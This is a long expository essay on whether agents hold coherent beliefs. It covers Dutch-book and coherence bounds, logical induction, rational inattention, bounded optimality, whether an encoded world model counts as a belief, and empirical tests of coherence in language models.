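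Let β be the discount factor. Let ε be the largest error in the rewards that the summary predicts, and η the largest error in the probability it gives to any event about its own next value. Finally, let S be the difference between the highest and lowest long-run values that the agent's plan assigns to its summaries. In one version of the bound, which Sinha and Mahajan present in a more general form, the total loss compared with the best use of the full history is at most

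2(ε + βηS)/(1 − β).

The summary can introduce an error of at most ε + βηS in a single step, and dividing by 1 − β adds this up over all future steps. The factor of 2 arises because the agent may both overrate the plan it chooses and underrate the best one.

Suppose the commuter's summary records only whether today's coat is wet, and β is 0.9. After a wet coat, the commuter can't distinguish a 0.93 chance of rain from a 0.69 chance using the summary, so the best single estimate is 0.81. That makes ε about 0.12. The prediction of tomorrow's coat is off by at most 0.04, and S is about 0.4. The bound on the total loss is about 2.7, equivalent to 0.27 a day.

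Her actual loss is zero, because carrying the umbrella whenever the coat is wet is optimal. The bound even exceeds the loss from ignoring the coats and never carrying the umbrella, which is 0.15 a day. The bound is loose because it counts every error in a predicted reward, including errors that never change a decision. A summary with small errors guarantees good performance, but the example shows that an agent can also perform perfectly with a summary whose errors are large.

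The guarantee weakens quickly when the present state has lasting consequences. If daily rewards lie between 0 and 1, S can be as large as 1/(1 − β). With S at this maximum and ε and η both at 0.01, the bound is 2 out of a possible 10 when β is 0.9, and 200 out of a possible 100 when β is 0.99, which guarantees nothing. If S stays at 1, the bound for β = 0.99 is only about 4 out of 100.

An agent can learn such a summary from data, but it must know the environment's probabilities to calculate an exact belief state. Sinha and Mahajan report that penalising prediction errors during training significantly improved two kinds of learning algorithm in the larger and more complicated grid worlds they simulated. This suggests that the agents trained on reward alone had learned less useful summaries. The penalty made no measurable difference to a method in which part of the learning system could already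 see the hidden state.

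## Agents short of computation

Even an agent that knows every probability in its environment may lack the computing resources to keep its beliefs coherent. The commuter could update on a colleague's coat with one multiplication, but the amount of computation can grow extremely fast as more facts are connected.

### How hard it is to check for coherence

Someone with credence 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B can't coherently have credence 0.6 in "A is false or B is true", because A must be true and B false with probability at least 0.5. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) takes this example from Nils Nilsson and proves that deciding whether credences in a long list of statements are coherent is NP-complete. If the answer to an NP-complete problem is yes, it has a short proof that is easy to check. But nobody knows a method that always finds the answer in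 a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

The problem is hard even when each statement involves at most two simple propositions. For example, an office has to put each employee on one of three shifts, and certain pairs of employees can't work together. Deciding whether a legal roster exists is a famous NP-complete problem, usually described as colouring a network with three colours. Now suppose the manager has these credences:

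- 1/3 that a given employee will be on a given shift
- 1 that a given employee won't be on both of two given shifts
- 1 that a given pair who can't work together won't both be on a given shift.

If a legal roster exists, rotating the shifts gives two more, and assigning probability 1/3 to each of the three reproduces all her credences. If none exists, no probability function can reproduce them, because every outcome with a positive probability would have to be a legal roster.

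With four employees, none of whom can work with any other, the manager has credences in 42 statements. A bookmaker who sells her a $1 bet on each statement collects $34, since 12 of the bets cost a third of a dollar each and the other 30 cost a dollar each. The bets pay at most $33 in total, however the shifts turn out. Yet her credences about any three of the employees are coherent, so a tester who checked three employees at a time would find nothing wrong.

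Georgakopoulos and colleagues consider only exact coherence, but their construction also shows that one kind of near-coherence is hard to check. If no legal roster exists, the bookmaker can guarantee himself at least a dollar by selling the manager a $1 bet on every statement. So if stakes are limited to a dollar per bet, her guaranteed loss is either zero or at least a dollar, and deciding whether it is below 50 cents is as hard as deciding whether a roster exists. The argument is weaker if we measure the loss per dollar staked, because the guaranteed dollar is then divided by the total staked on all the bets. The argument also doesn't rule out a quick test that tolerates larger errors in individual credences.

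These results concern the worst cases. Georgakopoulos and colleagues also give a fast method for lists in which each statement involves at most two propositions and the connections between propositions never form a loop. An agent can even be coherent with almost no computation if it picks one way the world might be and is certain of everything about it. Near-coherence therefore takes a lot of computation only if the agent must also keep its credences roughly where its evidence put them, as anyone who wants a large system to have sensible beliefs would require.

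### Coherent models with unaffordable answers

An agent that derives all its credences from one model doesn't have to check them for coherence. The probabilities in a Bayesian network, for example, together define a coherent probability function, whether or not its arrows represent causes. But the agent still has to calculate what the network implies. Dagum and Luby (1997) report in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that even approximating the probability of one variable given a single piece of evidence is NP-hard.

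The office roster shows why an approximation doesn't help. Suppose a computer assigns 30 employees to shifts at random and also tosses a coin. A light comes on if the coin lands heads and the roster is legal. A fault also turns the light on with probability 10⁻²⁰, whatever else happens. The manager sees the light on and wonders how likely heads is. If any legal roster exists, the computer had at least a 1 in 200 trillion chance of finding one, which is far more likely than the fault, so the coin almost certainly landed heads. If none exists, the fault must have turned on the light, and the probability of heads is 1/2. An estimate reliably within 0.2 of the right answer would therefore settle whether a legal roster exists.

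The example depends on an extremely unlikely fault, and Dagum and Luby's hardness result likewise covers networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. An agent whose model has no probabilities that close to 0 may have an easier task.

An agent might also act on random samples from a distribution without calculating any probabilities. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that, under reasonable assumptions, some distributions are easy to sample from even though their probabilities are hard to compute. The commuter could imagine possible afternoons one at a time, each with the right frequency, and still be unable to compute the probability of rain.

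### Possibilities the agent hasn't ruled out

Coherence requires an agent to be certain even of logical truths it hasn't had time to work out. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that if the 87,653rd digit of π is 7, a coherent agent must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

People plainly don't behave as if they were certain of all such facts. They say they don't know the 12th digit of π, or make stupid moves at chess. But Schwarz points out in *Logical omniscience* that we don't directly observe their credences, because "credence" is a theoretical term. A theory of credence has to explain this behaviour somehow.

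Ian Hacking's 1967 paper *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, reprinted 2012) opens with the problem of someone who must bet on a remote digit of π. To obey the theory, this person must compute the digit, even if doing so costs more than the prize. As a solution, Hacking suggested that an agent need only respect the logical facts it knows. On this view, a Dutch book shows an agent to be irrational only if the agent would lose in every possibility it hasn't yet ruled out.

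If the commuter has no idea what the digit is, she can give each of the ten possibilities credence 0.1. Once she computes it, she can rule out nine of them, and her credence in the tenth must be 1. Similarly, the office manager isn't irrational until she notices that four people, no two of whom can work together, won't fit into three shifts, although she will still lose her dollar if she buys the bets.

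This standard may be too easy to meet. The commuter could have credence 0.99 that the digit is 9 for no reason, as long as her credences in the other digits added up to 0.01. Garrabrant and colleagues object that proposals like Hacking's leave open what an agent's credences should be before it finds a proof.

### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as prices in a market. Every statement in a formal language has a share worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the reasoner sets a price for every share and must buy or sell at that price. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems.

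A trader exploits the market if its losses can never exceed some fixed limit while its possible gains have no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate these gains and losses by valuing the trader's shares each day in every way that the theorems published so far leave open. A market meets their logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. They call a reasoner whose prices meet the criterion a logical inductor.

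Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50 by then, and it gains 50 cents on every share it buys afterwards. Since it can keep buying forever, it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose it buys ten shares in one statement at 20 cents and ten in another at 30 cents, for a total of $5. If a theorem then shows that at least one of the two is true, the twenty shares together are worth at least $10, even if neither statement can be proved on its own.

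Prices like this might not exist if traders could respond to them in any way at all. For example, a trader could buy shares in the statement "this statement is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents" whenever they cost less than 50 cents, and sell them otherwise. It would then trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm pools the orders of more and more traders, each with a limited budget, and finds prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing.

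The criterion forces each price to converge, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. It also makes the prices coherent in the limit. If the price of a theorem approached 0.9, a trader could wait for the proof to appear and then make about 10 cents a day. If two statements couldn't both be true and the price of "one or the other" didn't approach the sum of their prices, a trader could buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one.

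The prices can also become accurate before the proofs are found. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input but takes ten times as long on each input as on the one before. Statement n says that the output for input n is one of these three numbers. A logical inductor's price for statement n on day n approaches 1, although the proof may not arrive until much later. If the price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and make at least 5 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the general argument that a trader could exploit the prices if an efficient method could find a pattern they failed to reflect.

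The criterion therefore requires some accuracy as well as coherence, unlike the ordinary Dutch book test, which the walker passed despite being badly wrong about the rain. If a reasoner kept paying 90 cents for bets on statements that later proved false, and a fast method could pick out those statements, a trader could make unlimited money by selling the reasoner those bets.

However, none of this has to happen by any particular date. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their convergence bounds as poor and their algorithm as impractical. They also prove that changing the prices on a finite number of days doesn't affect whether a market meets the criterion. A logical inductor could therefore price both a statement and its negation at 90 cents for a million days. No finite record of prices can show that a reasoner violates the criterion, so the criterion provides no counterpart to the bounds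 on nearly coherent credences.

The criterion also assumes that the reasoner has a price for every statement. It restricts how these prices may change over time, but it doesn't show that an agent must have such prices to make good decisions.

### What an inattentive agent's mistakes reveal

Economists have instead started from the agent's choices. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2015) ask which patterns of mistakes could come from an agent that acquires information only when it is worth the effort of getting it. They assume an observer who knows the agent's utilities and records how often it takes each action in each state of the world.

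Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the commuter glances at the sky before she leaves home. She takes her umbrella on 70% of rainy days and 30% of dry ones. With the utilities in the table of walks, she should take it when the chance of rain is above 40%. It rains on 50% of the days when she takes it and on 16% of the days when she leaves it. The first figure is above 40% and the second is below, so her choices are consistent with having learned something from the sky and used it sensibly.

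Now suppose she took the umbrella on 50% of rainy days and 40% of dry ones. It would then rain on only 35% of the days when she took it, and she would do better to leave it at home on all those days. The effort of learning about the weather can't excuse this mistake, because she could correct it without learning anything more. Caplin and Dean's test therefore includes a condition called "no improving action switches", which requires every action to be the best given the information the agent's choices reveal.

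A further condition concerns how the agent divides its attention between decisions. Suppose the commuter can read a forecast instead of glancing at the sky, and would then take her umbrella on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. On days when she has a job interview, all the utilities are twice as large. Her average utility, before subtracting the cost of attention, is:

| | Ordinary day | Interview day |
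|---|---|---|
| Glance at the sky | 0.742 | 1.484 |
| Read the forecast | 0.788 | 1.576 |

If she reads the forecast only on interview days, reading it must cost her between 0.046 and 0.092 more than a glance. If it cost less, she would read it every day, and if it cost more, she would never read it. But no cost could explain her reading it only on ordinary days, because she could read it on an interview day and glance on an ordinary day instead, gaining 0.046 in total over the two days with no extra effort. The condition "no improving attention cycles" rules out choices that such a swap, or a longer chain of swaps across several decisions, would improve. Choices are consistent with some cost of information if and only if they meet both conditions.

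With perfect information, the commuter would get 0.88 on an ordinary day, which is 0.138 more than she gets by glancing. The regret theorems would count that whole difference as regret, but under rational inattention she may have nothing to correct.

The probabilities that the test reveals, 0.5 and 0.16, are still only as-if beliefs. They are the frequencies of rain on the days when she takes each action, and a commuter who followed the rule "take the umbrella if the sky is grey" could produce the same figures without estimating any probability. She may also know more than the test reveals, because information that doesn't change her decision doesn't affect the record.

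### The best program for a given machine

Rational inattention assumes that the agent finds the best way to spend its attention, and that finding it is free. But deciding what to think about also takes thought. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that this decision is often harder than the original problem. They suggest judging the agent's whole program instead of its individual decisions or deliberations. A program is bounded-optimal if it achieves

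max over l in L of V(l, M, E),

where M is the machine, L is the set of programs that can run on it, E is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the average utility that the program achieves, including the effects of any delay.

Suppose a computer with 8 megabytes of memory plays tournament chess. A program that searched every possible line of play would eventually find the best move, but it would lose on time long before then. The number of programs that fit in the memory is enormous but finite, so at least one of them has the best average result against a given group of opponents, though Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which.

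One of the simpler cases is a machine that must sort each letter before the next one arrives. The machine has a set of rules, each with a running time and an average quality. Suppose three rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a deadline of six seconds, the best program runs only the 5-second rule. With a deadline of eight seconds, it runs only the 7-second rule. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first ten seconds, running all three rules from fastest to slowest scores 0.25 on average, and so does running the 5-second rule alone.

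Russell and Subramanian treat each rule as a black box. They are concerned at the outset with what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all". The probabilities in their definition belong to the designer, who uses them to average over environments, and the program needn't contain them.

For the commuter in the basement, a program that calculated the chance of rain would make the same decisions as the rule "carry the umbrella if the coat is wet", but more slowly. If delay does any harm, the rule is better, so the bounded-optimal program has no credence in rain at all. That program may also be open to a Dutch book, but if nobody in its environment offers such bets, the time and memory needed to remove the incoherence are better used for other tasks.

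A different task or machine can favour a program that does store probabilities. Suppose the commuter might be offered any of 10,000 different umbrellas. Yesterday's weather and today's coat combine in four ways, so a separate instruction for every case would take 40,000 entries. Storing one probability of rain for each combination, and comparing the relevant one with the value of the umbrella offered, takes far less memory.

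Richens and colleagues' theorem still applies to any machine whose best program is deterministic and good enough at enough goals. But a fast machine may be able to run such a program when a slow one can't, and then the best program for the slow machine need not encode a model.

Limited computation therefore changes which errors count as irrational. The manager who hasn't noticed that her roster is impossible and the commuter who gets wet after a quick glance at the sky may both be reasoning as well as they should. But computational limits don't by themselves imply that an agent has beliefs. Hacking's proposal and logical induction assume credences, Caplin and Dean's test yields only as-if beliefs, and a bounded-optimal agent may have no beliefs.

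## From an encoded model to a belief the agent holds

Researchers in interpretability study what goes on inside trained neural networks. They would like to be able to say that a capable network believes something in particular about its environment, and to find that belief and read it. The theorems about goals seem to offer an argument that such beliefs exist:

1. The agent is nearly optimal over a broad enough set of goals.
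2. Its policy therefore determines an accurate world model.
3. Something inside the agent represents that model.
4. This representation guides the agent's choices, so it is a belief.

The recovery theorem of Richens and colleagues shows that the first claim implies the second. No theorem shows that the second implies the other two without further assumptions. The first claim is false of many useful agents because they have only one task.

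### Agents with a single task

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an observer can learn about an environment from a policy that is optimal for a single reward. The environment has n states and m actions, and the reward depends only on the state. The policy is deterministic and has no memory, so it assigns one action to each state, and there are mⁿ possible policies. The observer starts by treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal. This always gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits, where a bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

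The proof works by swapping the effects of actions. Suppose the commuter has two states, home and office, and can leave each by bus or on foot. For every city in which her best policy includes taking the bus from home, there is another in which the effects of the two actions at home are swapped. Her best policy there is the same except that she leaves home on foot. Pairing cities in this way shows that each of her four policies is best in an equal share of them. Ties between policies have probability zero, so each share is a quarter, and learning which policy is best gives 2 bits of information about the city.

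An optimal policy provides the same small amount of information about the environment for every reward that isn't constant. With 20 states and 5 actions, an environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, but an optimal policy provides only about 46 bits. To learn one independent yes-or-no fact about each probability, an observer would need optimal policies for at least 41 different rewards.

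Harwood and colleagues leave nearly optimal policies for future work. A simple case suggests that the information a policy carries declines gradually as the policy gets worse. Suppose the commuter chooses once between the bus and walking, and each option's chance of getting her to work on time could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. If she always chooses the better option, seeing her take the bus rules out half of the possible pairs of chances. If the chance for her chosen option may be up to 0.1 lower than for the other, seeing her take the bus rules out about 40% of the pairs.

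### A wrong model that plans correctly

An agent with one task may contain an explicit model, plan with it and choose perfectly, even though the model is wrong. Suppose the commuter's bus can be early, on time or late:

| | Value to the commuter | True probability | Probability in her model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| On time | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Late | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The average value of taking the bus is 0.5 under either set of probabilities. Her model overestimates the chances of being early and of being late by 0.3 each, and the two errors cancel. She will make the same choice as someone who knows the true probabilities, whatever walking is worth.

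Then her employer announces that only lateness matters, so being early and being on time are both worth 1. The bus is now worth 0.8, but she values it at 0.5. If she would avoid being late 70% of the time by walking, she will walk when she should take the bus.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues studied models like the commuter's in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Many planning methods start with a guess at how good each state is. Each update improves the guess by adding the immediate reward to the discounted average of the guess over the possible next states. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and guesses if they always produce the same updates.

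Adding policies and guesses to the set leaves fewer models equivalent to the true one, until only the true one remains. In the earlier environment with 20 states and 5 actions, suppose a model has the right rewards and must give the right updates for every policy on ten guesses, none of them a weighted sum of the others. Up to 1,000 of its transition probabilities can still vary freely. Requiring the right updates on twenty such guesses would determine all its transition probabilities.

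*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) sets a weaker requirement, that the model give the right long-run value for every policy. Many models usually meet this requirement, and any policy that is optimal in one of them is also optimal in the real environment. For example, if the colour of the bus never affects the commuter's rewards, her model can predict any sequence of colours.

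The 2021 paper argues that this helps explain MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and Atari games by planning with a learned model. Under mild assumptions, training MuZero amounts to reducing an upper limit on the errors in these long-run values. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He 2023) found that the model was poor at evaluating policies it had not encountered, which limited how much planning could improve on the policy MuZero already had. MuZero partly avoids this problem because its learned policy steers the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate.

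MuZero therefore seems to have something like a belief, since a model inside it guides its choices, but success at its task doesn't guarantee that the model is accurate. The recovery theorem avoids this problem by using goals that each depend on a single transition. Similarly, if an observer asked the commuter to bet on how often the bus would be early, her errors could no longer cancel out.

### A table that passes every query

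An agent that is good at enough goals for the recovery theorem to apply may still not contain anything that represents the model.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every conversation of that length in which one side's replies all make sense. The list is finite because people can type only a limited amount in an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a conversation on the list that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced.

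A much smaller table can pass the recovery theorem's test. Suppose the bus is on time with probability 0.6, and the observer asks the usual question about 25 tries for every k from 0 to 25. A perfect agent taps its umbrella when k is 14 or less and raises it when k is 15 or more. A 26-line table can store all these answers. The observer sees the switch at 15, divides 15 by 25 and gets 0.6.

In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, the table would need 52,000 lines to cover all the transitions, plus directions for getting from each state to every other. It would easily fit on a phone. It would be optimal for every goal the proof uses, so its policy would determine an accurate world model. But each of the 52,000 lines would contain only the word "raise" or "tap".

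In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) thinks Block dismissed his own table-lookup machine too quickly. If cognitive science produced a program that modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert the program into a table without anyone thinking up the replies. The table would be an optimised version of the program, and McDermott argues that we should grant it whatever mental states we grant the original. The commuter's table could have been made in a similar way, if a program that stored the number 0.6 had worked out all 26 answers in advance.

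Even if McDermott is right about minds, his reply doesn't give an interpretability researcher anything to find, because the calculation with 0.6 happened before the table existed and nobody will discover it by examining the table.

### Who does the inferring

One might also suspect that the world model comes from the observer's procedure. The table's answers determine the probability 0.6 just as the axioms of arithmetic determine a distant digit of π, but someone still has to calculate it. Here the observer, who knows what the bets mean, does the calculation.

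Richens and colleagues raise a similar concern about other methods, such as the probes that interpretability researchers often use. A probe is a small program trained to read some feature of the environment from a network's internal activity. When a probe succeeds, it can be unclear whether the agent, the probe or the two together encode the world model. The recovery theorem's procedure involves no such training. It takes only the agent's policy as input, and it is the same for every agent and environment that meet the theorem's assumptions.

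This is a good answer to the question of where the information comes from. If the same procedure gives 0.6 for an agent in one city and 0.9 for an agent in another, the difference must come from the agents. But the procedure would also give those two numbers for two lookup tables, so the result doesn't show that either agent stores the information as a probability.

### Intelligence without representation

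The roboticist Rodney Brooks took a more radical view in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation". Richens and colleagues summarise his view as follows: the world is its own best model, and all intelligent behaviour can emerge from agents that perceive and act in a loop without learning explicit representations. For example, a commuter who looks out of the window before leaving home does not need a model of the weather.

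This works only if the agent can look before it has to commit. The commuter must raise or tap her umbrella before the first of her 25 rides, when nothing she can see indicates how often the bus will be on time. If she bets well whatever k is, her policy must already contain that information.

The theorem and Brooks's view are still largely compatible. Harwood and colleagues describe Brooks as arguing against the explicit representations that engineers once designed into AI systems. They point out that his argument leaves open whether successful systems rely on implicit models. The lookup table contains the information the theorem requires without explicitly representing a probability.

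Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents", and that this removes a key motivation for building agents without explicit models. The theorem shows that a general agent must acquire the information, but not that it needs a component that predicts the next state. A designer who finds such components hard to build can still try to do without one.

### What a short memory rules out

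A natural objection to the lookup table is that real agents don't have room for one. This is certainly true if the agent must be good at every goal up to some depth, not just the ones the proof uses. With only two simple sub-goals, there are 1,024 sequences of depth ten. Any selection of these can be joined with "or" to make a composite goal, which gives about 10³⁰⁸ composite goals, too many for any physical table to list.

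The smaller table can also be shortened into something more like a model. Each block of 26 lines contains only one switch, so a single number can replace the block. For the bus, that number is 15, which is 25 times the estimated probability. It takes 5 bits to store instead of 26, and the agent needs only the rule "tap if k is below the number, and otherwise raise". McDermott reports that Dowe and Hájek proposed a similar requirement for the Turing test, that a program be compact enough to compress information about the world.

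Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives one exact version of this reply, since the walker's shortest adequate note had to record the probability of rain. But if she has plenty of paper, she can copy out the whole weather report and work out what it implies in the evening.

Limited memory rules out a giant lookup table, but it does not determine what an agent uses instead. Large neural networks have a great deal of memory, and nothing in these results prevents one from combining memorised answers, rules that work for some goals and real estimates of probabilities.

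### Changing the number and watching the choices

An agent may also contain something that matches the world perfectly and still not have a belief. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, examines results in control theory according to which a controller that perfectly cancels out disturbances must, under certain conditions, have internal states that mirror the causes of those disturbances. Thobani shows that the suspension spring of a bicycle meets the formal definition of an internal model, because each height of the ground under the front wheel gives the spring a different length. He argues that a real internal model must make predictions about the world that the agent can use to guide its behaviour.

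The world model in the recovery theorem does better than the spring on prediction, since anyone who has the transition probabilities can use them to forecast what will happen. Whether the agent can use them is a separate question, which researchers can investigate by changing the agent's internal states. Suppose a researcher finds the number 15 in the commuter's memory and changes it to 20, as if the bus were on time 80% of the time. If the number was her belief about the bus, the change should affect all sorts of other decisions:

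- If walking gets her to work on time 70% of the time, she should stop walking and take the bus.
- If she can bet either on four punctual buses in a row or on two heads in a row from a fair coin, she should switch from the coin to the buses. The probability of four punctual buses has gone from 0.13 to 0.41, while that of two heads is still 0.25.

The original lookup table has no number that would do this. Changing one of its lines changes only one answer. In intermediate cases, the change affects only some of the decisions that depend on the bus. It would then be reasonable to say that the agent has the belief for some purposes only.

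Richens and colleagues warn that using this kind of test to establish that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. The test requires the agent to adapt its behaviour consistently when someone intervenes on its internal model, which they regard as equivalent to assuming that the agent has low regret under interventions. By the earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt, such an agent must already have a causal model.

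The charge is fair against someone who assumes that the agent will respond consistently, but it is much weaker against someone who makes the change and watches what happens, because the agent could fail the test, as the lookup table would. If only agents with a causal model respond consistently, a consistent response is good evidence of a causal model. The researcher must still decide in advance that 15 stands for a probability of 0.6 and work out which decisions ought to change. They can also try only a limited number of changes and decisions, so the agent might respond inconsistently to others.

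### What interpretability researchers can expect to find

Richens and colleagues leave open whether the agent uses the encoded model, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. But their theorem gives researchers a reason to look inside a competent agent and a way to judge some of what they find.

An agent's internal workings produce its policy, so whatever an observer can recover from the policy must also be recoverable, in principle, from those workings. Suppose an agent has a failure rate of at most 0.1 on goals with 25 tries, and the true probability of some transition is 0.5. An observer can then determine that probability to within 0.02 from the agent's choices alone. If a tool for reading the agent's internal states gives an estimate of 0.7, the tool has failed to recover at least some of the information behind those choices.

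The theorem doesn't specify where in the network the information is or what form it takes. To respond to a single goal, a network only has to choose between raising the umbrella and tapping it, and its activity may contain only that choice. The probability may show up only in how the choices vary across goals, or in the network's weights, the numbers set during training. Failing to find a probability by probing the network's activity on one goal is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't encode one.

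A network may also contain more than its policy reveals. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could learn an accurate world model and still perform badly because it makes planning mistakes. The theorem would then guarantee nothing, but a probe might still find the model.

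## What tests on trained systems show

Language models can answer questions about almost anything and, with suitable tools, pursue almost any goal stated in words, so they are the obvious systems to test for near-coherence and near-optimality. Most results from 2024 and 2025 describe models that newer ones have replaced, so studies from 2026 are the best guide to current models.

### Playing the bookmaker against fifteen models

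Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the measure from the minimax proof, the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee per dollar of total stakes. They showed each of fifteen models a stock's returns over the past 60 trading days and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with edges at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "between −1 and 1" or "not below −1". They asked each question in a separate session so the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

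In one particularly incoherent case, the model gave probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. If each bet pays a third of a dollar when it wins, a bookmaker who buys the first two bets from the model and sells it the third, at the model's odds, makes 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

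The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It lost an average of 0.2 cents per dollar, so the nearest probability function was on average within about 0.002 of all 14 of its forecasts. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, lost 20 cents per dollar. Recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in between.

The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But their Brier scores, averaged over the events, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Nobody can predict the next day's stock returns very well. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who gave every stock the curve's frequencies would score about 0.205. The models may therefore have differed much more clearly in coherence than in accuracy partly because the task left little room for accuracy to vary.

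Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found a similar link in an earlier study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, which used questions about news and world events. They checked particular relations between forecasts and scored violations both by an arbitrageur's profit and by comparison with the noise expected from a consistent but imprecise forecaster. Two checks on conditional forecasts correlated strongly with accuracy. The simpler one compares a model's credence in "A and B" with its credence in A multiplied by its credence in B given A. Conditional credences can be badly wrong while the unconditional ones look fine, as in the example of the walker's storm, so it makes sense that checking the conditional ones would be informative.

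Since coherent credences can still be false, the link probably exists because better training improves both coherence and accuracy.

### Coherent in one session, incoherent across several

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single query, its incoherence almost disappeared. Random variation doesn't explain the difference, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions when the questions were asked separately. The model seems able to make its forecasts fit together when it gets all the questions at once, but not to give the same forecasts when it gets the questions one at a time.

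Adding irrelevant remarks to the question made the model's answers more incoherent. In one remark, the user said that they knew little about forecasting but that their gut feeling was around 70%. This was among the remarks that raised incoherence most, and the worst of them raised it about tenfold. A likely reason is that the number raises the model's credence in both an event and its opposite, so that the two add up to more than 1. Even a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70% had a significant effect.

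Adding questions about the joint outcomes of two stocks raised the guaranteed loss by about 0.24 cents per dollar, roughly as much as the model's total loss on the simplest questions. Adding questions can never lower this loss, so a small loss on 14 events is only a lower limit on how incoherent the model's forecasts are as a whole.

Outright contradiction is rarer. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly asked models the same questions, chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could justify a changed answer. Leading models rarely contradicted themselves. Models retrained on a narrow set of examples often did, including on topics such as introspection and AI safety. Safety researchers use these retrained models to study particular flaws, so findings about their beliefs may not apply to ordinary models.

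### Whether one belief explains many answers

Coherent forecasts would be of limited interest if a model ignored them when it acted. The evidence on this has changed with the models.

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers gave each model part of a patient's record and measured its credence that the patient had diabetes, then supplied the rest of the record and measured it again. They also measured how likely the model thought the new information was if the patient had diabetes, and how likely if the patient didn't. From these measurements, Bayes' rule determines what the second credence should have been. The average squared gap between that value and the model's actual second credence was 0.06 for the best model (a typical error of about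 0.24) and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others.

For every model except GPT-4o, the later credence the model gave predicted the real diagnosis worse than both the credence calculated by Bayes' rule and the model's own first credence, which it formed with less information. This suggests that the intermediate credences are not to blame, even though it is hard to say how likely a set of blood measurements is.

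In a second experiment, the models gave credences on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then saw the market's probabilities and placed bets. Each model bet on the side its own credence favoured at most 79% of the time, and several did so less than half the time. However, each model mostly chose the same side whether Pal and colleagues told it to maximise its winnings or the logarithm of those winnings.

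The models' behaviour may be reasonable, because the instructions told them that the market was fair, and a sensible forecaster told this might move towards the market's price. Moving part of the way would make the bets smaller without changing their side. But a model that fully adopted the price would have no reason to prefer either side, so its choice would not be evidence of its earlier credence.

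How researchers measure a credence can also decide the result. Pal and colleagues tested whether models defend confident answers more firmly than doubtful ones when a user challenges them, and scored this on a scale from −1 to +1. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when they took its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers, and +0.64 when they measured confidence by sampling answers repeatedly.

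Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a model's belief as a hidden number and try to infer it from several answers at once. In one setting, the model reads a patient's details and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The other two settings are games of Werewolf, where players try to identify a secret enemy, and predictions of the results of social science experiments. They ask the model 16 questions about each of 500 cases per setting, some calling for a probability and others for a decision.

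Suppose the probability of disease inferred from a model's answers about a patient is 0.6. The model should then recommend a test if missing the disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, because testing is then worthwhile above a probability of 1/3. It should also accept a bet on equivalent terms, and decline to test if the instructions set a threshold of 0.7. Smolin and Wilder inferred the probability from one group of answers and used it to predict the rest.

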